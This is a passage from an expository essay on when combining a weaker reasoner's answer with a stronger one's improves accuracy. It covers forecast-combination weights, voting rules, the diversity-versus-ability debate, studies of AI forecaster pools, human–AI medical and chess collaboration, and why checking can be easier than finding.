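$$\frac{s^2w^2(1-r^2)}{s^2+w^2-2rsw}.$$

The economists Bates and Granger published these weights in 1969. Their example used two statistical models that predicted airline passenger miles in 1953, and *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) revisits it. Physicists use the same method to combine measurements, and *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (Lista, 2016) traces it to the 1930s.

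For the bridge analysts, $s=1$ and $w=2$, so the threshold is 0.5. The table compares the stronger estimate alone with the best mixture and an equal mixture.

| Error correlation | Best weight on the weaker estimate | Change in squared error, best weights | Change in squared error, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | −20% | +25% |
| 0.3 | 0.11 | −4% | +55% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% | +75% |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | −20% | +105% |

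The gain shrinks quickly as the correlation rises towards the threshold, and it is small whenever one analyst is much more accurate than the other. If the weaker analyst's typical error were £10 million, the threshold would be 0.1, and even with unrelated errors the best mixture would reduce the squared error by only 1%.

Weighting the two estimates equally is much riskier than using the best weights. If their errors are unrelated, the equal average beats the stronger estimate only when the weaker reasoner's typical error is less than about 1.7 times the stronger reasoner's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to 1.3 times.

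When the best weights are positive, Lista explains the threshold by treating $rsw$ as the part of the squared error that the two reasoners share, and the rest of each one's squared error as its own. With a correlation of 0.3, the analysts share 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for the stronger one and 3.4 for the weaker. Mixing can't reduce the shared part. It can reduce only the 0.4, and doing so adds some of the 3.4.

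If the stronger reasoner is ideal and both have the same data, the correlation is exactly at the threshold. Let $e$ be the ideal reasoner's error, and let the weaker answer differ from the ideal one by $d$, so that its error is $e+d$. Since $d$ depends only on the shared data and perhaps some random slips, it is uncorrelated with $e$, for the same reason that the cross term vanished in the earlier proof. The covariance of the two errors is then just $s^2$, and

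$$r=\frac{s^2}{sw}=\frac{s}{w}.$$

The weaker answer should get no weight, however good it is, if it is just a copy of the stronger one with unrelated noise added. *Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) gives this simple case for combining two forecasts.

### When the best weight is negative

Above the threshold, the best mixture moves away from the weaker answer. Suppose the weaker analyst always misses in the same direction as the stronger one and by exactly twice as much. If the stronger estimate is £103 million and the weaker is £106 million, the true cost must be £100 million. The weaker estimate is useful here because we can compare it with the stronger one to work out the size and direction of the stronger analyst's error.

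Radchenko and colleagues explain that negative weights arise when the forecasts tend to be too high or too low together. They also show that when the errors are highly correlated and similar in size, a small mistake about the correlation can change the best weights a great deal. The bridge rule, which doubles the stronger estimate and subtracts the weaker one, removes the error if the correlation is 1. If the correlation is 0.8, the rule's squared error is 60% larger than that of the stronger estimate alone, and if the errors are unrelated, it is eight times as large.

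Forecasters usually replace negative weights with zero. Radchenko and colleagues find that this often improves forecasts when the weights have to be estimated, although zero is rarely the best cut-off. For someone with two answers and only a short record from which to estimate weights, ignoring the weaker answer is safer than giving it a negative weight.

### Reading the weight from a record

You can find the best weight on the weaker answer without calculating $s$, $w$ and $r$ separately. For each past question, you can record how far the weaker answer and the truth were each above or below the stronger answer. The best weight is the slope of the best-fitting line through zero, with the truth's difference plotted against the weaker answer's. If the truth is on average £0.8 million above the stronger estimate when the weaker estimate is £4 million above it, the weight is 0.2. A flat line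 means that the disagreement doesn't help predict the stronger reasoner's error.

The smaller the likely gain, the more data this test needs. For the bridge analysts, the expected slope would be twice its standard error with 16 past projects if their errors were unrelated, and with about 90 if their errors had a correlation of 0.3.

The weights should come from past errors, not from the answers being combined. Lista illustrates the problem with two counts of the same thing. The uncertainty of a count is roughly its square root, so the lower count looks more precise and gets more weight. If the counts are 90 and 110, their weighted average is 99 instead of 100. Over many such pairs, the combined results are too low on average.

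### How much of the second answer is new

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the marginal value of a second source as how much the best decision improves when you have both sources instead of only the first. This can differ greatly from the second source's value on its own. For example, an AI model that reads the same X-ray as a specialist might help a novice a lot but the specialist hardly at all.

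Their paper is about a person with an AI adviser, but the mathematics applies to any pair. Each reasoner averages a set of equally informative cues, and the overlap, $\lambda$, is the share of the second reasoner's cues that the first already has. If the stronger reasoner comes first,

$$\lambda=\frac{rw}{s}.$$

The overlap is therefore the error correlation divided by the threshold. The weaker reasoner adds something if at least one of its cues is new.

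Suppose the stronger bridge analyst uses 80 cues and the weaker one uses 20, which makes the weaker one's typical error twice as large, as before. If all 20 cues are new, adding the weaker estimate reduces the squared error by 20%. If only ten are new, the reduction is about 6%, less than half as much, because the weaker estimate blends the new cues with ten old ones, and nobody who sees only the estimate can fully separate them. If the weaker analyst listed the new cues, the stronger one could add them directly and reduce the squared error by 11%. So it is better to ask the weaker reasoner for reasons as well as an answer.

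People often treat overlapping opinions as if they came from separate evidence, a mistake called correlation neglect. Someone who always weighted the two analysts 0.8 and 0.2, as if their errors were unrelated, would do worse than the stronger analyst alone once the correlation passed 0.31. At a correlation of 0.5, the squared error would be 12% higher than the stronger analyst's. Amin and colleagues prove that, for squared error and similar measures, the benefit of a second source is its marginal value minus a penalty for using it badly. In their model, when people neglect a large enough overlap, a person with AI advice never outperforms whichever of the two does better alone.

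Amin and colleagues also consider an AI that improves by drawing more cues from a fixed pool. As it improves, it has a growing share of the person's cues, while the share of its own cues that the person has stays about the same. This leaves the person with only the cues the AI can't access, such as how a patient looked on entering the room. Because their analysis assumes that both the person and the AI average their own evidence perfectly, a person who is weaker than the AI adds value only through those cues.

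### Adding up votes

A yes/no answer can't be moved partway toward another answer, as a numerical estimate can. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows. But his theorem gives every voter the same weight, and it takes about 40 voters who are each right 60% of the time to match one who is right 90% of the time.

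Nitzan and Paroush (1982) worked out how much weight each independent voter should get. A voter who is right with probability $p$ gets

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The formula assumes that both answers are equally likely beforehand and that each voter is equally accurate whichever one is true. A 90% voter has a weight of 2.20 and a 60% voter a weight of 0.41. Five 60% voters who all disagree with the 90% voter have a combined weight of 2.03, so it takes six, with a combined weight of 2.43, to outvote the 90% voter. In a larger group, the 60% voters who disagree with the 90% voter must outnumber those who agree by at least six, as in a 13 to 7 split.

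Such cases are rare, so the gain is tiny. A voter who is right 90% of the time and has six advisers who are each right 60% of the time should change their answer only when all six advisers disagree with it, which happens in fewer than one case in 100. The advisers are right in only 56% of those cases, so following the rule raises accuracy from 90% to 90.1%. Three advisers who are each right 70% of the time would raise it to 91%.

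A single weaker adviser should never change the verdict, but can still change how confident you are in it. Suppose one adviser is right 90% of the time and another, independent adviser is right 70% of the time. When they agree, they are right about 95% of the time, but when they disagree, the stronger adviser is right only about 79% of the time. This difference matters when your decision depends on how likely the answer is to be right, and not just on which answer is more likely.

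Two sources that are each almost worthless alone might be very valuable together. Amin and colleagues give an example with a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI model each detect 70% of cases and each raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. If only one has examined the patient and reports the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5%, too low to justify a risky treatment. If both report it, and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1%.

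This result depends mostly on the false alarms being independent. If half of the healthy people whom the doctor wrongly flags are also flagged by the model, perhaps because of the same harmless shadow on a scan, the chance of disease after two positive reports is only about 9%. Similarly, six voters who got their opinion from the same newspaper should count as one.

### Whether diversity beats ability

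The best-known argument for including weaker reasoners is a 2004 theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page about groups that search for the best solution to a problem, often summarised as "diversity trumps ability". *Great minds think different* cites it for the view that a varied group often solves complex problems better than the same number of very bright people who think alike.

In the theorem, each solver starts from a candidate solution and moves to better ones until it gets stuck. The next solver continues from there. Suppose there are four candidates, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. The best solver can get from either of the first two to the fourth, but gets stuck if it starts at the third. Its average over the four starting points is 3.75. A weaker solver can only get from the third candidate to the fourth, so it averages 2.75. Two copies of the best solver still average 3.75, because they get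 stuck in the same place. The best solver and the weaker one together always reach 4.

Hong and Page compare the top performers in a very large crowd with a group picked at random. The crowd can include many copies of each type of solver, so if it is large enough, the top performers are all copies of the single best type and get stuck in the same places. A large enough random group includes, for each place where one member gets stuck, another who can make progress.

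In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson calls Hong and Page's arguments "fundamentally flawed" and treats their paper as an example of the misuse of mathematics. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) also objects to the use of clones, an assumption it describes as unrelated to diversity or ability. It gives counterexamples in which the result fails without such assumptions, and proves an opposing theorem, "ability trumps diversity", from assumptions it presents as fairer.

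The criticism of the slogan is justified. The theorem assumes that no solver always finds the best solution, which rules out an ideal reasoner, and that some solver in the pool can improve any imperfect solution. It then compares varied solvers with identical ones. The best solver plus a helper can beat the best solver plus a copy of itself, which is a useful result, but it doesn't follow that less able groups generally do better.

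A further assumption, more important to someone with two answers, is that every solver can tell without effort or error which candidate solution is better. Under that assumption, a weaker member can never make the group's solution worse. When nobody can tell which of two estimates is closer to the truth, a weaker member can easily make the group's answer worse.

Page's related "diversity prediction theorem" is simple algebra. The squared error of a group's average equals the members' average squared error minus the spread of their answers, measured by the average squared distance from the group's average. For the bridge analysts with unrelated errors, that is 2.5 minus 1.25, or 1.25. This is half the analysts' average squared error, but still higher than the stronger analyst's, which is 1. The theorem does not guarantee that a group's average will beat its best member.

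How much diversity matters also depends on the task. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, earlier research found that diversity mattered more than individual ability for estimating quantities, while ability tended to matter more for difficult technical or mathematical problems. In the paper's own simulations, groups used a set of cues to choose the better of two options, and diversity mattered more under some conditions and ability under others.

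### A test on software projects

*When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (Ihsine and Ihsine, 2026) tested several ways of mixing estimates on records of completed software projects. One set of 145 projects, Kitchenham, includes an estimate made by a person. Ihsine and Ihsine compared it with estimates from three statistical models that predicted the work required from the size of the software. They repeatedly used 70% of the projects to fit the models and mixing weights, and the other 30% to test them.

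The person was much more accurate than the models, so the person is the stronger reasoner here. The person probably knew things about each project besides its size, so this isn't a fair test of the claim. It is still a good test of the threshold, which applies whatever the reason for the difference in accuracy.

The errors in the table are on a logarithmic scale, so an error of 0.239 is a miss by a factor of about 1.27, and 0.455 is a miss by a factor of about 1.58.

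| Method | Weight on the human | Average error | Root of average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 1 | 0.239 | 0.358 |
| Equal weights | 0.25 | 0.455 | 0.597 |
| Weights based on accuracy alone | 0.61 | 0.318 | 0.417 |
| Best weights, none negative | 0.90 | 0.250 | 0.356 |
| Best weights, negatives allowed | 0.89 | 0.256 | 0.359 |

The accuracy-based weights, which are proportional to the inverse of each source's squared error, give a rough estimate of the threshold. The three models together received 39% of the weight. If they were about equally accurate, each one's typical error was about 2.2 times the human's, which gives a threshold of 0.46. The correlation between the models' errors and the human's was only 0.31 to 0.34, below the threshold, so the models should get some weight, though not much.

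From these figures, the formula gives the models a combined weight of about 7% and predicts that the root-mean-square error will fall by about 1%. In the test, the best non-negative weights gave the models a combined 10%, and the root-mean-square error fell by about 0.5%. The average error, which counts large misses less heavily, rose slightly. With equal weights, the formula predicts a root-mean-square error of about 0.60, very close to the 0.597 that Ihsine and Ihsine found.

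Using three models helped little because their errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.92. By the formula, averaging all three reduces their squared error by only about 5% compared with one. Equal weighting still gave the models three times the human's weight in total.

The average error under equal weights was 90% higher than the human's, and this was the only effect that remained statistically significant after Ihsine and Ihsine corrected for the number of comparisons and the reuse of the same projects. In three other sets of projects, which had no human estimates, every method of mixing the models reduced the average error, by 1.3% to 8.6%, but none of these reductions was clearly different from zero.

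The small weight on the models in the Kitchenham projects is also uncertain. With 145 projects, a weight of 7% would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the best weight could easily be zero. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, reports that errors in estimating the best weights are especially large when there are many forecasts to combine.

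A record can also go out of date. In one set, Ihsine and Ihsine used projects completed by 1986 to set the weights and tested them on 19 projects from 1987 and 1988. Equal weights had reduced the average error by 5.8% when the projects were split at random, but increased it by 1.6% in this test. The best non-negative weights still reduced it by 5.7%, although 19 projects are too few to prove much. They advise starting with the most accurate single source and adopting a mixture only if it does better on later projects.

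## Combining the two answers

Someone who has both answers can combine them by a rule chosen in advance, or show them to a person who makes the final decision. Rules fitted to past results have often improved forecasts, usually by a few per cent. People who see the answers of a more accurate AI system usually do better than people working alone, but worse than the AI system alone.

### Rules for mixing probabilities

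A linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities. A log-odds pool first converts each probability $p$ to its log-odds,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

then adds these up with weights and converts the total back to a probability. Log-odds are zero at 50%, 1.39 at 80% and 4.6 at 99%, so a forecast close to certainty counts for more in a log-odds pool than in a linear one.

| Two forecasts | Linear, weights ½ and ½ | Log-odds, weights ½ and ½ | Log-odds, weights 1 and 1 |
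|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | 70% | 71% | 86% |
| 80% and 80% | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| 99% and 50% | 75% | 91% | 99% |

The last column is right for forecasters who start from even odds and have entirely separate evidence. A forecast of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and two separate pieces of evidence of that strength give odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. If both forecasters read the same evidence, the combined answer should stay at 80%. The best weights therefore depend on how much the evidence overlaps, which is hard to know without a record.

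To learn weights from such a record, a computer tries different weights on questions whose outcomes are known and keeps those with the lowest Brier score. The weights don't have to add up to one. With weights of 0.45 and 0.23, a linear pool turns forecasts of 80% and 60% into 50%, which is lower than either. Lowering the forecasts makes sense if both forecasters tend to overstate the chance of a "yes". But the same correction could improve a single forecaster's predictions, so a learned pool can do well even if combining the forecasts adds little.

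### Pairs of weaker AI forecasters

Peng, Luo and colleagues asked in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (September 2026) whether two AI forecasters together could match a third that was more accurate than either. They used ForecastBench, a benchmark that collects AI models' forecasts of real events and scores them once the outcomes are known.

They sorted 313 model set-ups into 91 families and chose the set-up in each family that had answered the most questions. Seventy of the chosen set-ups fitted into 16 overlapping groups of 7 to 18 forecasters. The members of each group had all answered the same set of more than 1,000 yes/no questions.

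Peng and colleagues randomly split each group's questions in half, using one half to learn the weights and the other to score the forecasts. They made the forecaster with the best score on the test half the group's benchmark, then tried every pair of the remaining forecasters, 1,121 pairs in all.

| Rule | Groups where at least one pair matched or beat the benchmark | Pairs that matched or beat it |
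|---|---|---|
| Linear, learned weights | 11 of 16 | 315 (28%) |
| Log-odds, learned weights | 8 of 16 | 84 (7%) |
| Linear, equal weights | 8 of 16 | 70 (6%) |
| Log-odds, equal weights | 8 of 16 | 52 (5%) |

With learned linear weights, the best pair came within 5% of the benchmark's Brier score in all 16 groups, and 96% of pairs did at least as well as both of their members. Larger pools hardly helped. The number of groups with a winning pool rose to 12 with three forecasters and fell back to 11 with four or five.

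In one group, the benchmark was Claude 3 Opus, with a Brier score of 0.180. A pair made up of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large did better, scoring 0.152 at a third of the price per word of input. Only two of the 16 groups had a winning pair that cost less than the benchmark.

### How much of the gain comes from pooling

A group counts toward the 11 if any of its pairs won, and the groups had between 15 and 136 pairs. If each pair had a 5% chance of winning by luck and the pairs were independent, at least one would win in 54% of groups with 15 pairs, and in almost every group with 136. Real pairs share members, so luck has a smaller effect than this, but it still inflates the result.

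Peng and colleagues also chose the benchmark by its test score, but this biases the comparison against the pairs. The best of 18 forecasters probably had some good luck on those questions, so the pairs had to beat an inflated score. A fairer test would choose both the pair and the benchmark on the training half and compare them on the test half. For someone who picks a weaker pair without knowing the test results, the 28% success rate is a better guide than 11 out of 16.

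Selection can't explain all the wins. In the Claude 3 Opus group, 27 of the 28 pairs won. When Peng and colleagues required at least 4,000 shared questions, which reduces the role of chance, at least one pair won in eight of nine groups, and 65 of the 97 pairs won overall.

The random split causes a smaller problem. Some ForecastBench questions come in related sets, such as whether it will rain in both of two cities and whether it will rain in only the first. If one question from a set is in the training half and another is in the test half, the weights have been fitted to data that partly reveals the test answer. In separate tests on politics and finance, Peng and colleagues kept related questions together, and pairs still won in eight of the 12 politics groups and all nine finance groups.

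Recalibration is a more serious alternative explanation. Peng and colleagues corrected each weaker forecaster separately by fitting two numbers that stretch and shift its log-odds. The best corrected forecaster matched the benchmark in seven groups but matched the best pair in only two. They conclude that recalibration can't generally explain the gains.

However, they didn't recalibrate the benchmark, so the pairs' corrected forecasts were compared with its raw ones. In the five groups where pairs did especially well, the best pair's weights add up to between 0.66 and 0.79, so the rule lowered the forecasts as well as mixing them. In one finance group, the winning pair's weights were 0.54 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and zero for its partner. The pair scored 0.201 and the benchmark scored 0.247, so cutting one model's forecasts almost in half was enough to beat the benchmark.

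The "weaker" models were also not always weaker by a broad measure. In three of those five groups, the benchmark was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024. One of the pairs that beat it combined DeepSeek R1 with GPT-4.5, which was the best AI model tested in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 there, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. That pair may therefore have included a more capable reasoner than Llama.

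The models also had different information. ForecastBench set-ups differ in their prompts and in the information they provide, and Peng and colleagues chose among them by the number of questions answered. The models' training data end at different dates too. A pair could therefore beat the benchmark because one member had information the benchmark lacked. The result is useful to someone who can't get or afford the best forecaster, but we can learn little from it about what weaker reasoning adds to stronger reasoning.

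### Adding a model to a market or crowd

*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) tested whether a less accurate forecast can improve a good existing one, using 4,974 yes/no questions. The existing forecasts came from prediction markets (where people bet on events), crowds of forecasters, and statistical models. The researchers added forecasts from four open AI models, which were given only the question, its date and the rules for settling it.

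Suppose a market gives a 70% chance of an interest rate cut and the AI model says 55%. With a weight of 0.2 on the model, the combined forecast is 67%. Past results give the best weight, as they did for the bridge estimates. Write $g$ for the market's forecast, $f$ for the model's and $y$ for the outcome. Using the best weight lowers the Brier score by

$$\frac{E[(f-g)(g-y)]^2}{E[(f-g)^2]}.$$

This is zero if the model's disagreements with the market have no relation to the market's errors, no matter how large the disagreements are.

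Tiwari and colleagues learned separate weights for each source and pulled them towards a common set when a source had few past results. For each forecast, they used only outcomes already known on that date, which is a stricter test than a random split. They also recalibrated the existing forecasts before comparing them with the mixture.

The best AI model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts (0.095 against 0.076). Adding all four models still improved the existing forecasts' score by 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 4.9%), though the gain depended on the source.

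| Existing forecast | Questions | Brier score | With AI models | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket (market) | 1,904 | 0.0601 | 0.0597 | 0.6% |
| Manifold (market) | 1,037 | 0.0731 | 0.0694 | 5.1% |
| INFER (crowd) | 601 | 0.0716 | 0.0668 | 6.7% |
| Statistical models of US economic data | 214 | 0.1678 | 0.1600 | 4.7% |

The Polymarket gain is too small to distinguish from zero. More generally, the number of participants seems to matter. The AI models' combined weight averaged 0.20 on the quarter of market and crowd questions with the fewest participants, and 0.03 on the quarter with the most. A busy market may already reflect most of what a model could add.

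The gain was almost as large on 1,173 later questions that the researchers had also set aside, but its confidence interval included zero. The models also made their forecasts after the events had happened. Their training data supposedly ended earlier, but some knowledge of the outcomes may have leaked into it.

Stronger systems may still improve on the forecasts of heavily traded markets. In a 2025 technical report, the AIA Forecaster, an AI system that searches for news before it forecasts, was less accurate than the consensus on these markets, but a mixture of the two was more accurate than the consensus alone.

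The order in which people collect the answers also matters. When Tiwari and colleagues showed the AI models the existing forecast first, the models' Brier score improved from 0.102 to 0.098. But the possible gain from combining the models' forecasts with the existing one fell by more than half, because the models' forecasts had moved towards it. *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (2024) reports a similar result for GPT-4 and Claude 2. Seeing the median human forecast made both models more accurate, but not as accurate as a simple average of the human forecast and the model's original one. It is therefore better to get the second answer before revealing the first, and then combine them using a rule.

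### Accuracy and correlation

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the best mixture of a fixed number of AI forecasts on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Many leading models made highly correlated predictions, so asking another similar model added little. Grok 4 contributed more than its accuracy alone would suggest, because its predictions were less like the others'.

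*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) puts the correlation between AI forecasters' errors at 0.77. If $k$ equally accurate forecasters have an error correlation of $r$, averaging them helps as much as averaging

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

independent ones. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore worth about 1.2 independent models (the paper gives 1.3). The human forecasting community in that study was also much more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best AI model.

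The paper calls this lack of variety a monoculture. But forecasts of uncertain events have correlated errors even when the forecasters make unrelated mistakes. If a 30% event happens, everyone who said about 30% is wrong in the same direction. Suppose unavoidable uncertainty contributes 0.12 to each forecaster's Brier score and unrelated mistakes contribute another 0.04. Their error correlation is then 0.12/0.16, or 0.75. If both forecasters halve the 0.04, the correlation rises to 0.86, even though they don't think any more alike.

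This may partly explain a finding in *Crowdsourced versus large language models forecasting* (Jeddi, Segovia-Martin and Servan-Schreiber, 2026). According to Peng and colleagues, more accurate AI forecasts tended to be closer to people's combined forecasts. Two good forecasters should agree more often than two bad ones, because the good ones are both close to the probability that the evidence supports.

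As the stronger forecaster improves, mixing in the weaker one helps less. In the example, mixing two equally good forecasters removes 0.02 from a score of 0.16, or 12.5%. If one of them cuts its mistakes from 0.04 to 0.01, the best mixture removes only 0.002 from its score of 0.13, or 1.5%.

A second judgement can still be valuable when neither judge is much better than the other, if they use different methods. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* compared people's probabilities for 48 matches with those implied by betting odds. Averaging two people's estimates reduced the gap by 12% when both had reasoned analytically, 11% when both had used intuition, and 30% when one had used each method.

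### When nobody knows how good the other answer is

Learning weights requires past results, which a new AI model may not have. Byun and Wilder (July 2026) asked in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* when a person can be sure of gaining from an AI model whose accuracy on the task they don't know. The person can compare the model's answers with their own, but can't yet check them against the truth.

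The method starts with the part of the model's answer that the person couldn't have predicted from their own. If the two sets of errors are negatively correlated, and the model's answers rise at least a little with the truth, this part must contain information that the person's answer lacks. The person can then add a small, fixed fraction of it to their own answer and expect a smaller squared error, however good the model is.

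If the errors may be positively correlated, the guarantee requires

$$\gamma<\delta\times\text{(noise share)}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the lowest covariance the model's answers could have with the truth, and $\gamma$ is the highest covariance its errors could have with the person's. The noise share is the share of the variation in the person's estimates that comes from error. If $\delta$ is 0.5, a person with a noise share of 50% can tolerate a $\gamma$ of up to 0.25, but a person with a noise share of 10% can tolerate only 0.05, so an accurate person needs much more assurance that the model's errors differ from their own.

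Byun and Wilder then measured correlations between people's errors and GPT-5's. On forecasts of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was 0.22. They tried several prompts to make the model's errors differ more from people's, but only the one asking for contrarian reasoning turned a correlation negative, bringing it to −0.34. That prompt raised the model's own squared error by 23%, but mixing the resulting forecasts with the people's reduced the people's error by 6.5% after calibration, compared with 2.7% for the ordinary prompt.

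On ForecastBench, they report a correlation of 0.96 and almost no gain from combining the two answers. That correlation warrants caution because the raw squared errors behind it are 0.51 for people and 0.45 for GPT-5, both worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

### Letting a person decide

A person who makes the final decision can use facts that no rule contains, but can also ignore a good answer. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), is the best summary of how this balance worked with earlier AI systems. It covers 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, each of which measured how people alone, AI alone and the two together performed.

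On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. When people were more accurate than the AI system, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI system was more accurate, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone by 0.54.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the combination, because the better of two measured scores is partly due to luck, but this can't explain a loss as large as 0.54. The losses came mainly from tasks that involved making decisions. The combination did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image.

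Later medical trials used much more capable models. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose, with or without GPT-4. Everett and colleagues (2025) gave 70 clinicians a system that produced its own diagnosis, compared it with theirs and commented on the differences. Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical problems and asked them to name a relevant condition. The table shows percentage scores from these trials and two examples from the meta-analysis.

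| Task | People without AI | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming birds in photographs | 81 | 73 | 90 |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |
| Diagnosis by doctors (Goh) | 74 | 92 | 76 |
| Diagnosis by clinicians (Everett) | 75 | 90 | 82 to 85 |
| Naming a condition, general public (Bean) | 47 | 95 | 35 or less |

People added to the AI system's accuracy only on the bird task, where they were already more accurate than the AI. In Everett's trial, clinicians scored much higher with AI than without it, and their scores with it didn't differ significantly from the AI's alone. Whether they saw the AI's diagnosis before or after giving their own made no significant difference.

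Bean's trial is the most striking but the least comparable, because the AI models working alone received the full written case, while members of the public had to describe the problem themselves and often left out important details. They also often failed to pick the right condition when the model suggested it. Some of the loss therefore came from poor communication rather than poor judgement.

Combining doctors with GPT-4 worked better for treatment decisions. Goh and colleagues (2025) found that doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher on patient management questions than doctors without it. They did about as well as GPT-4 alone, so here the doctors didn't reduce its accuracy, but they didn't measurably improve it either.

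*AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested forecasting by 991 people, each with access to one of three AI assistants. Two of the assistants used GPT-4 Turbo, one with instructions to follow the methods of superforecasters and the other with instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group's assistant used an older, weaker model. Both GPT-4 Turbo groups were about a quarter more accurate than the control group, although one unusual question strongly affected the comparison between those two groups.

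Surprisingly, the badly instructed assistant helped. It may have provided useful facts or made people think longer, but as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out, the trial doesn't isolate the cause. The trial also doesn't settle whether people would have done better by copying the good assistant, because its main comparison was between groups of people.

### Why the last word costs accuracy

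Suppose an AI system is right on 900 of 1,000 yes/no cases and a doctor is right on 750, with independent errors. They disagree on 300 cases, of which the AI is right on 225 and the doctor on 75. A doctor who always accepts the AI's answer gets 900 right. One who keeps her own answer in a third of the disagreements, chosen at random, corrects 25 of the AI's errors but replaces 75 of its right answers with wrong ones, so she gets 850 right.

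To beat the AI, she must be more than three times as likely to overrule it when it is wrong as when it is right. If the AI is right 98% of the time, she must be more than 16 times as likely. As the AI becomes more accurate, she has to be better at spotting its errors but sees fewer of them to learn from.

Goh's diagnosis trial is consistent with people overruling right answers. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but access to it raised the doctors' score by only two points. In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues (2023), radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own, and treated the two as independent when they weren't. On average, AI help didn't improve their accuracy.

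People also accept wrong answers. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained to use AI, six written cases with advice from an AI model. For half of the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73%, compared with 85% for the others. The trial shows that bad advice can mislead trained doctors, but not how often this happens in practice, because real systems don't make serious errors in half of their cases.

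Telling a doctor to trust the AI more would reduce the first kind of mistake and increase the second. Only better knowledge of which cases the AI gets wrong would reduce both. An experienced doctor may know which of her own diagnoses are unreliable, but she also needs to know which of the AI's are. A fluent explanation may make a wrong answer look as good as a right one.

Agarwal and colleagues therefore suggest that, unless radiologists' habits can be corrected, it is usually better to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI. MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, similarly used a rule to divide the work. An AI system scored the scans of about 53,000 women. One radiologist read each low-scoring scan and two read each high-scoring scan, with the AI's marks to help them. Another 53,000 women had the usual two readers without AI.

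Screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and the radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. In the final results, published in 2026, cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common in the AI group. The trial had no group with AI alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added. But using a rule to decide where to direct their attention worked better than the standard arrangement.

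### Human and computer chess teams

Chess is a good test of the claim because both players see the whole board and so have the same information. In 1998, the world champion Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. It ended 3–3. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, and he concluded that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

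The best-known success came in 2005, at an online "freestyle" chess tournament open to any mixture of people and machines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. In a 2010 essay, Kasparov argued that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone.

The amateurs probably added little chess knowledge. They compared several chess programs (engines), knew which kinds of position each one handled well, and made the computers search more deeply where it mattered. Engines of that period calculated far better than people but misjudged some long-term plans, so a person could learn where to distrust them. Doctors with a new AI system usually lack this knowledge.

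The evidence that the teams were stronger is weak. One tournament win is a small sample, and the entrants used different computers and engines. A person who runs three engines and picks among their moves should be compared with a program that does the same. In a large freestyle event in 2014, teams won 53 games and engines playing alone won 42. If the two sides had been equally strong, the teams would have won at least 53 of those 95 games about 15% of the time.

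Engines then improved until people had little left to correct. The best ones now have ratings of around 3,600 on computer lists, while no person has ever exceeded 2,882. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but at face value the gap means the highest-rated person in history would score less than 2% against a top engine. If such a player overrules the engine, the change is far more likely to be a mistake than a correction.

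It is hard to say exactly when human partners stopped making chess engines stronger. The best evidence would be a long match between an engine and the same engine with a human partner, on identical computers and with equal thinking time, but the freestyle tournaments weren't set up this way. The closest thing to a continuing test is correspondence chess, where players can use engines and take days over a move. Almost every game in recent world championship finals has been a draw. A skilled person may still choose better openings or direct the engine's search more wisely, but we can no longer tell from the results when both sides play nearly perfectly.

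## Using the weaker reasoner as a checker

Someone who could never have found an answer may still be able to tell that it is wrong. This is a second objection to relying on the stronger reasoner alone, and it holds even when the weaker reasoner has no good answer to contribute. On some questions, telling good answers from bad ones takes far less ability than producing a good one.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

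Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8051 takes 23 divisions if you try the prime numbers in order, because the first one that works is 83. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. A clever solver might notice that 8051 is 90² − 7², which gives the factors 90 − 7 and 90 + 7 at once, but a checker can verify the answer without noticing this.

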